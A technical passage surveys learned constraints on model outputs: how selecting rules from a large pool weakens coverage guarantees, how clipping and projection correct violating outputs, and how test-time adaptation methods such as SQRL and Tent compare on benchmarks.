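Suppose each of the 292,129 rules had as its bounds the full range of 67 independent values. Average coverage would be 97.1%, but about 2,100 rules would fall below 90% by chance. Their intervals would tend to be narrow because their samples missed the extremes. Someone who picked the 400 tightest rules, hoping to catch the most errors, could end up with mostly these.

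SQRL uses a milder criterion, keeping rules whose training and validation intervals agree. Chance would have to distort both intervals in the same way to produce a false agreement. But validation data used to choose the rules can't also serve as an independent check on them.

The same problem arises when choosing between models. Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, studied what happens when someone builds K conformal prediction sets from the same calibration data and keeps the smallest, which they call "a form of cherry-picking". The crudest argument adds up the K chances of a miss, which for 292,129 sets guarantees nothing. They proved that, for independent data and sets controlled by a single threshold, the guaranteed coverage drops by no more than about

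[√(ln(2K) / 2) + 1/3] / √n

The loss the formula allows grows slowly with the size of the candidate pool, K, because K appears only inside a logarithm, but it can still be large. With 292,129 candidates and 500 calibration examples, the allowed loss is 13 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take about 85,000 examples. These figures are only a rough guide for SQRL's rules, which have two limits each.

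Yang and Kuchibhotla restore the full guarantee by splitting the data into three parts. The operator trains the candidates on the first part, chooses among them on the second, and recomputes the chosen set's threshold on the third. The guarantee holds because the third part had no influence on the choice. For SQRL, this would mean keeping the form of the 400 selected rules but relearning their bounds from fresh data.

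Getting enough examples for a bound is easy with single boxes but difficult with large batches. The heart disease dataset has about 70,000 patients, enough for only 17 separate batches of 4,096, but a two-sided 98% bound needs at least 99. Batches of 256 would provide more than 270, but statistics vary more in small batches, so the bounds would be wider and catch fewer errors.

The other remedy is to correct for the whole pool before choosing from it. To be 95% confident that all 292,129 rules have at least 98% coverage, an operator can allow each one a failure probability of 0.05/292,129. If the bounds are full ranges, this requires about 920 independent values per rule, compared with 236 for a single rule. The 95% confidence then holds for any selection from the pool, including the 400 tightest. The drawback is again that the bounds are loose, with an average coverage of 99.8%.

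Choosing a method separately for each new case is riskier than using the same one throughout. An operator with several valid intervals for the same quantity might always use the narrowest. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. With 50 methods, for instance, one picked at random for each case returns an empty set, and the other 49 return every possible answer. Each method's set contains the right answer 98% of the time, but the smallest set is always empty, so the operator is always wrong.

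A Bonferroni correction would fix this by requiring 99.96% coverage from each of the 50 methods. Hegazy and colleagues propose a less strict solution, in which the operator chooses partly at random to limit how much each method's chance of being chosen depends on the case. In one version, no method's chance can exceed 4%, twice what it would be if all 50 were equally likely. The operator then never uses the widest half of the sets, and 99% coverage from each method guarantees 98% for the chosen one.

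## Clipping and projecting the output

Once an operator has learned bounds and estimated their coverage, something has to happen to the outputs that violate them. The simplest correction is clipping. If the bounds are a and b and the model predicts f, the corrected output is

clip(f) = max(a, min(f, b))

Clipping leaves predictions inside the learned interval unchanged and moves the others to the nearer end. Suppose a model fills in missing heart rates in hospital records, and the interval is 40 to 100 beats per minute, which contains 98% of past heart rates. A prediction of 130 would become 100, and a prediction of 72 would not change.

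The clipped value always satisfies the bounds, but it is more accurate only if the true value is closer to the bound than to the original prediction.

### Several outputs at once

Clipping each number separately doesn't work when a rule links several of them. The ratio rule for cars, for example, depends on both the height and the width of a box. Projection handles such rules by moving the output to the nearest point that satisfies them all. If C is the set of allowed outputs and f is the model's output, now a list of numbers, then

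Π_C(f) = the point z in C that minimises ‖z − f‖²

where ‖z − f‖² is the sum of the squared differences. If every rule is a separate interval for one number, this amounts to clipping each number.

The street-wide box is 1,400 pixels wide and 60 high, and the nearest box that satisfies the ratio rule is 1,397.4 wide and 97.8 high. Nearly all of the change is in the height because one pixel of height affects the ratio of such a flat box much more than one pixel of width.

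The nearest valid output depends on the units. In a hospital record, a one-degree change in body temperature would count the same as a change of one heartbeat per minute, though it matters far more to a doctor. Dividing each measurement by its standard deviation first makes the changes more comparable.

Projection can be slow when many rules overlap, since fixing one violation may cause another. In *Homogeneous Linear Inequality Constraints for Neural Network Activations* (Frerix, Nießner and Cremers, 2019), processing 59,000 small images took 82 seconds with a projection at the end, but 0.46 seconds with the rules built into the network. Newer methods are faster. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) splits the rules into two simpler sets and alternates between them, typically 50 times, until the output is very close to the true projection. On newer hardware, the network and projection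 together took 0.28 seconds for 1,024 problems with 1,000 variables each.

Some rules are curved, such as an upper limit on a box's area. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, handle these by replacing the rules with straight-line approximations at the current output, taking a step towards satisfying them, and repeating:

new output = f − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r

Here r is the vector of violation sizes, J contains the rate at which each constrained quantity changes with each output, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a damping term that shortens the steps. Suppose the area limit is 4,000 square pixels and a box measures 100 by 50 pixels. Without damping, the first step shrinks the box to 96 by 42, an area of 4,032, and the second brings the area within 0.1 square pixels of the limit.

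Goertzen and colleagues proved that the violations shrink towards zero if the constraints are smooth enough, the damping is strong enough, and the procedure never gets stuck at a point where small changes no longer reduce the violation. They tested the method on a simulated vehicle steering around an obstacle. After 500 steps, the solutions' objective values averaged 1.4% above the optimum, and the largest remaining violation was 0.058, in the equations of motion. All these constraints were given in advance. The same procedure would satisfy learned bounds just as closely, whether or not they were correct.

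### Replacing or withholding the output

Nonlinear models such as neural networks occasionally produce wild economic forecasts. Forecasters sometimes replace such a forecast with a more conventional number instead of clipping it. In *Forecasting performance of three automated modelling techniques during the economic crisis 2007—2009*, Kock and Teräsvirta (2011) credit the name of this procedure, the "insanity filter", to Swanson and White, who wrote about it in the 1990s.

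Clipping preserves some of the model's information, since a heart rate clipped to 100 is still high. Replacing the prediction with a typical value, such as 70, discards it completely. Replacement makes sense if a violation usually means that the model has failed, but not if the model tends to get the direction right and only exaggerates the size. It is also risky in unusual times, because a filter based on calmer years could discard a correct forecast of a collapse. Kock and Teräsvirta studied forecasts of industrial production and unemployment during one such period, the 2007–2009 crisis, when both moved exceptionally far.

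The operator can also withhold the output, which is the right choice for the street-wide box because no change of shape will make it correct. But a person or another system must then take over, and sometimes neither is available. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* that a collision-avoidance system on an unmanned aircraft can't just report an error and stop, so they correct its output instead.

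### Why projection is safe if the truth obeys the rules

If the allowed set is convex and contains the true answer, projection never increases the squared error. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as with an interval or the range of boxes allowed by the ratio rule.

Let f be the prediction, y the truth and p the projection of f onto the set C. The proof takes four steps:

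1. Move from p a fraction t of the way towards y. Both points are in C, so the new point, p + t(y − p), is in C as well.
2. No point in C is nearer to f than p is, so ‖f − p − t(y − p)‖² ≥ ‖f − p‖². Expanding the left side and dividing by t gives 2(f − p)·(y − p) ≤ t‖y − p‖², where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding them up.
3. This holds for every t between 0 and 1, however small, so (f − p)·(y − p) ≤ 0. Geometrically, the directions from p to f and from p to y form an angle of at least 90 degrees.
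4. Write f − y as (f − p) + (p − y) and expand the square: ‖f − y‖² = ‖f − p‖² + ‖p − y‖² − 2(f − p)·(y − p). The last term can't reduce the total, so ‖p − y‖² ≤ ‖f − y‖² − ‖f − p‖².

The squared error therefore falls by at least the square of the distance moved. If the true heart rate is 90, clipping 130 to 100 reduces the squared error from 1,600 to 100. The reduction of 1,500 is more than the guaranteed minimum of 30², or 900.

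The result holds for every output, not just on average, and makes no assumption about the model. But it requires a convex set, which some learned rules don't produce. SQRL's conditional rules allow a car box with a ratio below 0.81 to be up to 1,655 pixels wide, but limit a box with a ratio between 0.81 and 1.16 to 614. Square boxes of 700 and 750 pixels both break this limit, but the nearest allowed box is narrower for the 700-pixel square, at 614 by 700, and wider for the 750-pixel square, at about 820 by 664. The larger square needs a smaller change to bring its ratio below 0.81 than to meet the 614-pixel limit. If the true box measured 614 by 700, projecting the 750-pixel square would more than double the squared error, even though the true box satisfies the rule.

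The correction must also move the output to the nearest point that satisfies the limits, or it can increase the error. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of projection, which scales all the outputs down by the same factor until they satisfy the limits. Suppose two outputs have upper limits of 10 and 1, the model predicts 10 and 1.2, and the truth is 10 and 1. Projection to the nearest point gives the right answer, while scaling gives 8.3 and 1, which increases the error from 0.2 to 1.7.

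### When the truth lies outside the bounds

A learned bound doesn't meet the theorem's main condition, because some correct answers lie outside it. For a prediction f above the upper bound b, clipping changes the squared error by

(y − b)² − (y − f)² = (f − b)(2y − b − f)

Since f is greater than b, this is positive exactly when y is greater than (b + f)/2. Clipping therefore makes the prediction worse when the true value is above the midpoint between the bound and the original prediction. With b = 100 and f = 130, the midpoint is 115.

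The table shows the squared error for different true heart rates if the operator leaves the prediction at 130, clips it to 100, or replaces it with a typical value of 70:

| True value | Left at 130 | Clipped to 100 | Replaced with 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3,600 | 900 | 0 |
| 90 | 1,600 | 100 | 400 |
| 105 | 625 | 25 | 1,225 |
| 115 | 225 | 225 | 2,025 |
| 130 | 0 | 900 | 3,600 |

Clipping helps even when the true value is slightly outside the bounds, such as 105. But by the same midpoint argument, replacement does worse than clipping whenever the true value exceeds 85, and worse than leaving the prediction alone whenever it exceeds 100.

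The safety of clipping depends on how often the correct value is extreme when the model predicts an extreme value, since the operator clips only then. A good model predicts extreme values mostly when the correct value is extreme, so clipping can often be wrong even though only 2% of correct values lie outside the bounds and only 1% lie above the upper one.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a heart rate of 130, the rest have 90, and the operator clips any prediction above 100 to 100. A good model predicts 130 for 120 patients and is correct for 80 of them (67%). Clipping those 120 predictions raises their average squared error by 100. A poor model predicts 130 for 210 of the same 10,000 patients and is correct for only 10. Clipping those 210 predictions lowers their average squared error by about 1,390.

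Clipping a prediction f down to a bound b raises the average squared error if the true values, among cases where the model predicts f, average more than the midpoint between f and b. Some models are right on average at every level of prediction, so patients with a predicted heart rate of 130 really do average 130. Clipping such a model's prediction raises the average squared error by (f − b)², or 900 when 130 is clipped to 100. A well-trained model could easily be like this, because it learned from data like those used to set the bounds and may already account for how rare extreme values are.

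An operator can check this by comparing the errors with and without clipping on calibration data. Only the cases that clipping would change are informative, and these are rare. The good model above exceeds the bound in 1.2% of cases, so 500 labelled examples would include about six, and finding 100 would take more than 8,000. With 100 such cases, the operator could also estimate their average true value and replace the predictions with that instead of the bound. No other single replacement value gives a lower squared error on average.

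### How errors in a learned set affect the result

There is a limit to the harm that projection onto a convex set can do, even if the truth lies outside. Projection never moves two points further apart, a property that Frerix and colleagues also use in their analysis. If d is the distance from the truth to the learned set, it follows that

‖Π_C(f) − y‖ ≤ ‖f − y‖ + d

Projection can therefore add at most d to the error. If the truth is 130 and the upper bound is 100, d is 30, and clipping a perfect prediction adds an error of 30. The further a bound is from the correct answer it excludes, the more error it can add.

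When a single output is clipped, any error in the bound carries over to the clipped value. If the operator learns an upper bound of 104 instead of 100, every clipped output is four too high, and predictions between 100 and 104 go uncorrected. With several outputs, projection can enlarge the error. Suppose one learned rule requires the second output to be at most equal to the first, and another requires it to be at least 0.9 times the first plus 5. The allowed region narrows to a corner where both outputs are 50, and projection moves a prediction of 40 for both to that corner. If the learned constant were 6 instead of 5, the corner would be at 60, so an error of one in the rule would change each output by ten.

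Rashwan and colleagues analyse this problem for upper limits learned from data, with an application to transmission power in mobile networks. Their network learns the factor by which to divide the outputs. For instance, dividing an output of 130 by the correct factor of 1.30 gives 100, but dividing it by a learned factor of 1.25 gives 104. They prove that a learned factor with the right mathematical structure is the exact factor for some other set of limits, so the corrected output obeys those learned limits exactly and the true limits only approximately. The paper also bounds how far the two sets of limits can differ.

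### Choosing another label

Labels have no distance between them, so an operator can't move a classifier's output to the nearest allowed value. A classifier scores every label and outputs the one with the highest score. If a rule forbids that label, the operator can choose the one with the next-highest score.

Leino and colleagues developed a more general version, the self-correcting layer, for rules about the order of the scores. Their main example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that there is no conflict. One of its rules says that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score. The layer works in three steps:

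1. It checks which rules apply to the current input.
2. It looks for an order of the labels that satisfies all of them, trying first the orders that keep the model's top label in first place.
3. It hands out the original scores again in the new order.

In one of their examples, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The model's five scores are 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, with "clear of conflict" first, so they break the rule. The layer changes them to 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500, which leaves the second label on top. Swapping just the 100 and the 140 would also have satisfied the rule, so the layer may reorder the lower labels more than necessary.

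If some order of the labels satisfies the rules, the layer outputs one that does. It withholds an answer only if the rules contradict each other. The layer keeps the model's top label whenever the rules allow that label to come first. This proves that if the rules always allow the correct label to come first, the layer never turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

As with projection, the guarantee depends on the correct output satisfying the rules, and a learned rule has exceptions. If violations of a rule are errors 92% of the time, as with the pedestrian rule, the layer would replace eight correct labels in every 100 violations, so accuracy improves only if the new label is right in more than eight of the other 92 cases. It is right in all 92 if there are only two labels, but with a hundred labels, the next-best one may well be wrong too. Learned rules can also contradict each other on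 some inputs, so the layer would withhold more answers than it does with carefully written rules.

Leino and colleagues tested the layer on 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 of which violated at least one safety rule. With the layer added, all 45 satisfied their rules and accuracy remained at 100%, whereas retraining the networks to obey the rules lowered accuracy by nearly six percentage points. These results provide little evidence about whether the layer corrects mistakes, because the test took the original networks' answers as correct, which gave those networks 100% accuracy by definition, and no test input required a change of top label.

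In another experiment, an image classifier used 100 labels divided into 20 groups, and the rule required its five highest-scoring labels to be in the same group. The classifier violated this rule on about 98% of images. The layer eliminated the violations in less than a millisecond per image. It did not reduce accuracy, as expected, because reordering the labels below the top one can always satisfy the rule.

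### Adding projection only at inference time

Researchers disagree about how much is lost when the projection is added after training instead of during it. This matters to an operator who cannot retrain.

Frerix and colleagues found that adding projection after training sacrificed very little accuracy. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, their network had to produce the most similar picture that satisfied a checkerboard rule, under which 16 tiles alternate between bright and dark on average. A network trained without the rule, with projection added afterward, came within 1% of the lowest possible error. A network with the rule built in came within 9%, probably because it was harder to train.

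The task was about as favourable to late projection as possible, because the unconstrained network only had to copy its input and the projection then enforced the rule. The experiment also doesn't compare early and late projection directly, because the network with the built-in rule didn't use projection during training. It constructed each picture from 1,552 basic patterns that obey the rule.

Grontas and colleagues made that comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. Their networks are trained to minimise a cost instead of matching known answers. On one benchmark, the solutions' cost was on average 2.2% above the optimum when the projection was added only at inference time, and 0.2% above when the networks were trained with it in place. More training reduced the 0.2% to 0.07% but didn't improve the 2.2%. Still, 2.2% is within the 5% that they accept as optimal.

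They also give a simple example of how late projection can fail. The output must not exceed x, but the cost is lowest at x + 2. A network trained without the limit learns to output x + 2. Projection reduces this to x, even though the best allowed output is x − 2. With a single output, this can happen only if the cost has more than one low point.

With several outputs, late projection can fail even when the penalty is simple. Suppose two customers each want two tonnes of goods and a lorry carries two in total. The penalty is the sum of the squared shortages, with the second customer's multiplied by nine. Without the lorry's limit, the best plan delivers two tonnes to each. Projection cuts both deliveries to one tonne, for a penalty of 1 + 9 = 10. Delivering 0.2 tonnes to the first customer and 1.8 to the second would reduce the penalty to 3.6. Projection misses this plan because it treats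 a missing tonne the same for both customers. An operator who knows the penalty weights can include them in the projection's measure of distance, which in this case gives the best plan.

The two results differ mainly because the networks had different objectives. Frerix and colleagues measured success by the distance to a known picture, and projection minimises the same kind of distance. In Grontas and colleagues' problems, the nearest allowed answer may be far from the one that minimises the objective. Goertzen and colleagues make the same argument for training with the correction in place. Predicting heart rates or drawing boxes is closer to Frerix and colleagues' task, so adding projection after training should do little harm to accuracy as long as the true answer satisfies the rules. A model that plans routes or allocates a budget is closer to the problems Grontas and colleagues studied.

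Training with the correction in place doesn't always help. Leino and colleagues tried it with their self-correcting layer and saw no clear advantage over adding the layer after training. Schneider and Kuhn (2026) explain one difficulty in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*. Projection sends many different outputs to the same point on the boundary, so small changes in those outputs don't affect the result and training gets no signal for improving them. For example, clipping at 100 turns both 130 and 150 into 100, so both produce the same error.

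A smooth correction can pull every output towards a fixed point inside the allowed set, so that different outputs stay different. This suits a network trained with the correction in place, but if the correction were added to a finished model, it would also change outputs that already satisfied the rules.

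## Adjusting a few parameters on the inputs met in use

Clipping corrects one output at a time and doesn't fix the cause of the errors. If rain makes a detector draw its boxes too wide, clipping narrows only the boxes that break a rule. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model itself, so one change can improve every output with the same problem, but it can also make correct outputs wrong.

### Learning without correct answers

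Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the correct answers. Each step calculates the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Test-time adaptation works the same way, but its loss can depend only on the inputs and the model's outputs, because the correct answers are unavailable.

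Tent (2020), a common baseline in later work, uses the entropy of a classifier's output as its loss. Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible labels. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33, while 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67. Lowering the entropy therefore makes the classifier more confident, which helps if its preferred label is usually right. Otherwise, Tent reinforces the error, and repeated updates can make the model collapse, a problem that *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) addresses with extra penalties.

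*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey of more than 400 papers, sorts methods by whether they adjust the model, the inference, the normalisation, the sample or the prompt. Many methods change only the normalisation layers. A batch normalisation layer rescales each internal value x as follows:

output = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. In use, the layer normally keeps the μ and σ of the training data. Suppose these are 5 and 2, and rain lowers the typical value of x to 3. The fraction is then −1 for a typical input instead of 0, and later layers receive unfamiliar values. The simplest form of adaptation recalculates μ and σ from the new batch, which brings the fraction for a typical input back to 0 and requires no loss function. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile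 Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2026) argues that such updates often miss more complex changes in the activations. Tent also adjusts γ and β by following the gradient.

### SQRL's loss

Naik and colleagues build such a loss from the learned rules. An output that satisfies a rule has a loss of zero. If it breaks a one-sided rule, φ ≥ a, the loss is

min(a − φ, 1)

For a two-sided rule, a ≤ φ ≤ b, it is

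min[(a − φ)(b − φ), 1]

Outside the interval both brackets have the same sign, so their product is positive. For a car box with a height-to-width ratio of 0.04, the loss is (0.07 − 0.04) × (2.77 − 0.04), or 0.08. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of unlabelled test inputs and run the model on them.
2. Compute the loss for every rule and take the average.
3. If the average is above zero, calculate its gradient and update the parameters of the batch normalisation layers, leaving all others fixed.
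4. Repeat for a set number of iterations.

Some statistics, such as the F1 score, have no usable gradient. The F1 score depends on label counts, which jump when a predicted label changes, so Naik and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation.

Because the two distances are multiplied, the slope of the loss just outside a bound equals the width of the interval. If a heart rate may range from 40 to 100 and a body temperature from 36 to 38, the slopes are 60 and 2, so the loss rises thirty times as fast per unit of heart rate as per unit of temperature.

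### How the cap can remove the gradient

Naik and colleagues cap the loss at 1 to avoid very large values. But a capped loss is constant, so its gradient is zero. Suppose a model predicts a heart rate of 130 when the bounds are 40 and 100. The product is 90 × 30, or 2,700, so the loss is 1. At 129 the loss is also 1, so the gradient gives no reason to lower the prediction. The result depends on the units:

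| Unit | Bounds | Prediction | Product | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats per minute | 40 to 100 | 130 | 2,700 | 1 | 0 |
| Standard deviations of 20 beats from a mean of 70 | −1.5 to 1.5 | 3 | 6.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds of beats per minute | 0.4 to 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.2 |

With values in beats per minute, only predictions up to about 100.02 have a gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation raises that limit to 106, so a prediction of 130 still has none. Taken literally, the formula doesn't directly correct the largest violations, which are the most likely to be errors. Rescaling each measurement so that bounds and predictions all lie between 0 and 1 solves the problem, because the product then can't exceed 1.

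The medical time series must have been on a similar scale, since a mean squared error of 0.0077 in the original units would mean a typical error of less than a tenth of a heartbeat per minute. F1 scores already lie between 0 and 1. The detector is harder to explain because five of its six statistics are in pixels, so a box that exceeds a 614-pixel width limit by even a hundredth of a pixel would hit the cap. Either the code rescales the boxes, or the rules on the unitless ratio accounted for most of the effect.

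BrachioLab's released code, *sqrl*, has a separate folder for each task. The instructions for the sentiment task, *Code of SQRL for Semantic Analysis task*, give a learning rate and a number of passes but do not mention the cap or the units. Someone writing a new version could drop the cap and limit the length of the gradient instead, which shortens large steps but keeps their direction.

### Models without batch normalisation

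The published algorithm updates batch normalisation layers, but the models for heart disease, medical time series and sentiment are transformers, which usually use layer normalisation instead. Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation within each example, not over a batch. In Naik and colleagues' tests, recalculating batch statistics changed nothing in these three models, as expected if they have no batch normalisation layers.

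The algorithm as printed would therefore have no parameters to adjust in these models, yet it reduced violations in all three. It probably updated the γ and β of the layer normalisation, though neither the paper nor the sentiment instructions specifies this. In *Revisiting Layer Normalization for Point Cloud Test Time Adaptation*, Yazdanpanah, Bahri and colleagues explain why recalculating statistics often fails on such models. With large batches and many features, layer normalisation already brings each value to a mean near 0 and a variance near 1 across the batch, so standardising again is unnecessary and often harmful. They recommend adjusting only the mean and scale that follow this step.

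Updating every parameter can seriously reduce a model's performance. When Naik and colleagues tried this on the heart disease model, AUC fell from 80.10 to 71.17, and the update removed 30.6% of violations instead of 38.1%. Scores for the other two models they tested hardly changed, with the image classifier at 80.40 instead of 80.51 and the detector at 26.87 instead of 27.01.

### The 2023 results

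Naik and colleagues adapted each model on unlabelled test inputs and used the correct answers only to score it on those same inputs. Their rivals were recalculated batch statistics, Tent, two methods that treat the model's own predictions as correct labels (robust and conjugate pseudo-labels), and MEMO, which lowers the entropy across several altered copies of each input. The table gives the best rival separately for each measure:

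| Task and score | Before | SQRL | Best rival | Violations removed by SQRL | Most removed by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical time series, squared error × 10⁻³ (lower is better) | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 68.7% | 18.7% |
| Objects in rain, mean average precision | 25.49 | 27.01 | 25.70 | 31.4% | 0.2% |
| Objects in Cityscapes, mean average precision | 56.15 | 56.91 | 57.13 | 6.1% | 0.2% |
| Objects in KITTI, mean average precision | 44.23 | 44.27 | 44.84 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
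| Heart disease, AUC | 80.10 | 80.12 | 80.10 | 38.1% | 1.8% |
| Image classification, accuracy | 80.47 | 80.51 | 80.51 | 22.2% | 11.6% |
| Financial sentiment, accuracy | 84.02 | 86.08 | 86.08 | 15.7% | 15.7% |

The rules helped the detector most in rain, where SQRL gained 1.52 points and no competing method gained more than 0.21. In ordinary Cityscapes scenes and on KITTI, a method without rules scored higher than SQRL. The tiny effect on KITTI is unsurprising, because the bounds came from KITTI and many of the remaining violations may come from correct but unusual boxes.

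On the medical time series, conjugate pseudo-labels achieved most of the improvement without rules. They cut the error to 5.6 while removing only 12.7% of the violations. SQRL removed five times as many violations but lowered the error only a little further, to 5.2. The error score also covers only about 13% of the values the model filled in. About 80% of the 1,680 values in each stay were missing from the start, so nobody could check the model's estimates of them. Naik and colleagues hid 60% of the rest, or about 200 values per stay, and scored the model on those.

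AUC is a poor measure of the effect on diagnoses of heart disease, because it depends only on how the model ranks the patients. Lowering every patient's score by the same amount would reduce the number of diagnoses, and so could change which F1 rules the batch breaks, but would leave AUC unchanged. After adaptation, an average batch still broke about 241 of the 400 rules.

On sentiment, SQRL increased the number of test sentences classified correctly by about 20 out of 969. Tent and MEMO reached the same accuracy, and conjugate pseudo-labels removed as many violations as SQRL did.

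### How fair the comparison was

SQRL made up to 60 passes (epochs) over the test inputs, while the rival methods made "a few epochs". Naik and colleagues followed the rival methods' default settings because more passes can cause overfitting. This precaution is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of SQRL's lead came from the extra passes. The released instructions for the sentiment task list the same command, with 50 passes, for every method, and SQRL had no lead on that task. A better test would report every method's results after each pass.

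The violation counts also favour SQRL because it was the only method optimised to reduce them. Its large reductions show that the optimisation worked, but they don't show that the outputs improved. Tent was also at a disadvantage on the detector, because entropy requires label probabilities and box coordinates don't have them. Naik and colleagues substituted a loss that rewards large outputs, though there is no obvious reason why larger values should make better boxes.

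The comparison omits clipping, which would have been a natural baseline on the medical time series. Each of the 35 rules there sets an interval for one measurement, so clipping would have removed every violation in one step. It would also have reduced the error wherever a prediction broke a rule but the true value was within the bounds. Unlike clipping, adaptation can change predictions that break no rule, but without this comparison we can't tell how much of the improvement came from those changes.

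An operator filling gaps in old hospital records has all the inputs in hand and can make 60 passes over them before releasing an answer, but a car has to respond to each image as it arrives. Naik and colleagues give no results for a single pass.

Finally, the heart disease results rest on fewer patients than they seem to. The violation total corresponds to 67 batches of 4,096, but the test set has about 14,000 patients. If the batches came from the test set, as the paper states, each patient appeared in about 20 of them. The reported spread of ±0.0% is therefore a poor guide to how results would vary with new patients.

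In *TabLog*, a later method for tables, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) represent a collection of logic rules as a neural network and adapt that network at test time. They report that the method performs as well as or better than other adaptation methods for tables. However, the operator has to train the model in this form from the start, so the method can't correct an existing one.

### Size and shape as constraints in medical images

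Medical scans suit this approach because a new scanner changes how an organ looks but not its anatomy. Bateson, Lombaert and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Test-Time Adaptation with Shape Moments for Image Segmentation*, adapted networks that outline organs by labelling every pixel. One network was trained to outline parts of the heart in MRI scans and adapted to CT scans. Another was trained to outline the prostate in one hospital's scans and adapted to those from another hospital.

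Their loss has three parts:

loss = entropy + KL(R, R̄) + λF

R is the share of the image that each structure occupies and R̄ is the share expected from the clinical literature. KL measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they match. F penalises deviations from a target for the structure's position or its spread around its centre, and λ weights this penalty. The method adapts to each patient separately and changes only the γ and β of the batch normalisation layers. It makes 150 passes with the first two terms and 200 more with all three.

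The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. In percentages, the results were:

| Method | Heart | Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.8 | 67.2 |
| Tent (entropy only) | 48.2 | 68.7 |
| Entropy and size | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Entropy, size and spread | 76.5 | 79.5 |
| Entropy, size and position | 80.0 | 80.2 |
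| Network trained on labelled scans of the new kind | 89.2 | 88.9 |

For the heart, the size statistic alone accounts for most of the improvement over Tent. But the method also used tags that an operator might not have. These tags showed which slices of each scan contained the structure, and the method set the expected size to zero in the others. Tent's loss does not use these tags. The targets for position and spread came from the network's own predictions, averaged over the patient's slices, so they could be wrong if the network misplaced the organ in most slices.

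Bateson and colleagues intended F to allow a deviation of 10% in either direction, but the printed formula doesn't. For a value m and a target t, it reads

F = max(0, m − 0.9t)² + max(0, 1.1t − m)²

With a target of 100, a value of 105 should incur no penalty, but the printed formula gives 15² + 5², or 250. The penalty is lowest at exactly 100, where it is still 200, so the formula pulls every value towards the target itself. Reversing the two subtractions gives the intended tolerance.

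A later benchmark found much smaller benefits. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods in Medical Image* *Segmentation*, tested 20 methods on seven kinds of image, starting from the same type of network. Four of their comparisons gave these Dice scores:

| Images | No adaptation | Tent | Shape constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 90.9 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
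| Photographs of the retina | 89.5 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| Skin lesions | 85.3 | 85.6 | 84.3 |
| Bowel tissue under a microscope | 80.3 | 78.9 | 79.3 |

The shape constraints beat Tent by more than 30 points on heart scans but by less than half a point on chest X-rays, and on skin lesions they did worse than no adaptation. Skin lesions and glands lack the fairly standard size and position of lungs, so a fixed expectation is less useful for them. The other networks also had less room to improve because they started from much higher scores than the heart network. The benchmark cites Bateson and colleagues' 2022 paper for this method but labels it AdaMI, the name of an earlier method by the same group, so there is some doubt about which version it tested.

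On all four kinds of image, the best method gave each new image the general appearance of the training images before the network processed it, without changing the network. It scored 96.6 on chest X-rays.

### Learning what a normal shape looks like

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Test Time Energy Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation*, replace chosen statistics with a second neural network that learns to recognise abnormal shapes. To get bad outlines, they add noise to training images, choosing it to increase the first network's errors. They compare the resulting outlines with the correct ones, patch by patch, and train the second network to tell good patches from bad.

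In use, the second network estimates the probability P that each patch is bad, and the loss for the patch is −log(1 − P). The loss is 0.11 when P = 0.1 and 2.30 when P = 0.9. Unlike SQRL's capped loss, this loss still has a gradient for the worst patches. For each batch, the method updates the batch normalisation layers in ten steps and then restores the original parameters, so errors can't accumulate across batches.

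When a standard network was applied to heart scans from another dataset, the method raised its Dice score for the left ventricle from 59.0 to 76.9, compared with 65.8 for Tent. With a stronger network, the score rose from 68.4 to 76.1, only two points above Tent. On spinal cord scans, the method had the best average over six pairs of hospitals, but on two of the pairs another method beat it by 13 and 23 points. The second network correctly classified more than 92% of patches as good or bad. This accuracy is less impressive if few patches were bad, because always answering "good" would then also score highly.

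A learned shape model has the same weakness as a learned bound. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may do poorly if, for example, it is trained on views of two heart chambers and then applied to views of four. The correct outline would count as abnormal under the shape model, and adaptation would push the network away from it.

They adjust the first network's parameters instead of the outline because following the gradient directly from the outline could lead to shapes unlike any that network produces. The second network was not trained to score such shapes, so its scores would become unreliable. Changing the parameters keeps the outlines closer to the kind the first network normally produces.

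### Why neither compliance nor accuracy is certain

Clipping calculates an output that satisfies the bounds, whereas adaptation only takes a set number of steps that tend to lower the average loss. Because all inputs pass through the same adjusted layers, the average can fall while some outputs break rules they previously satisfied.

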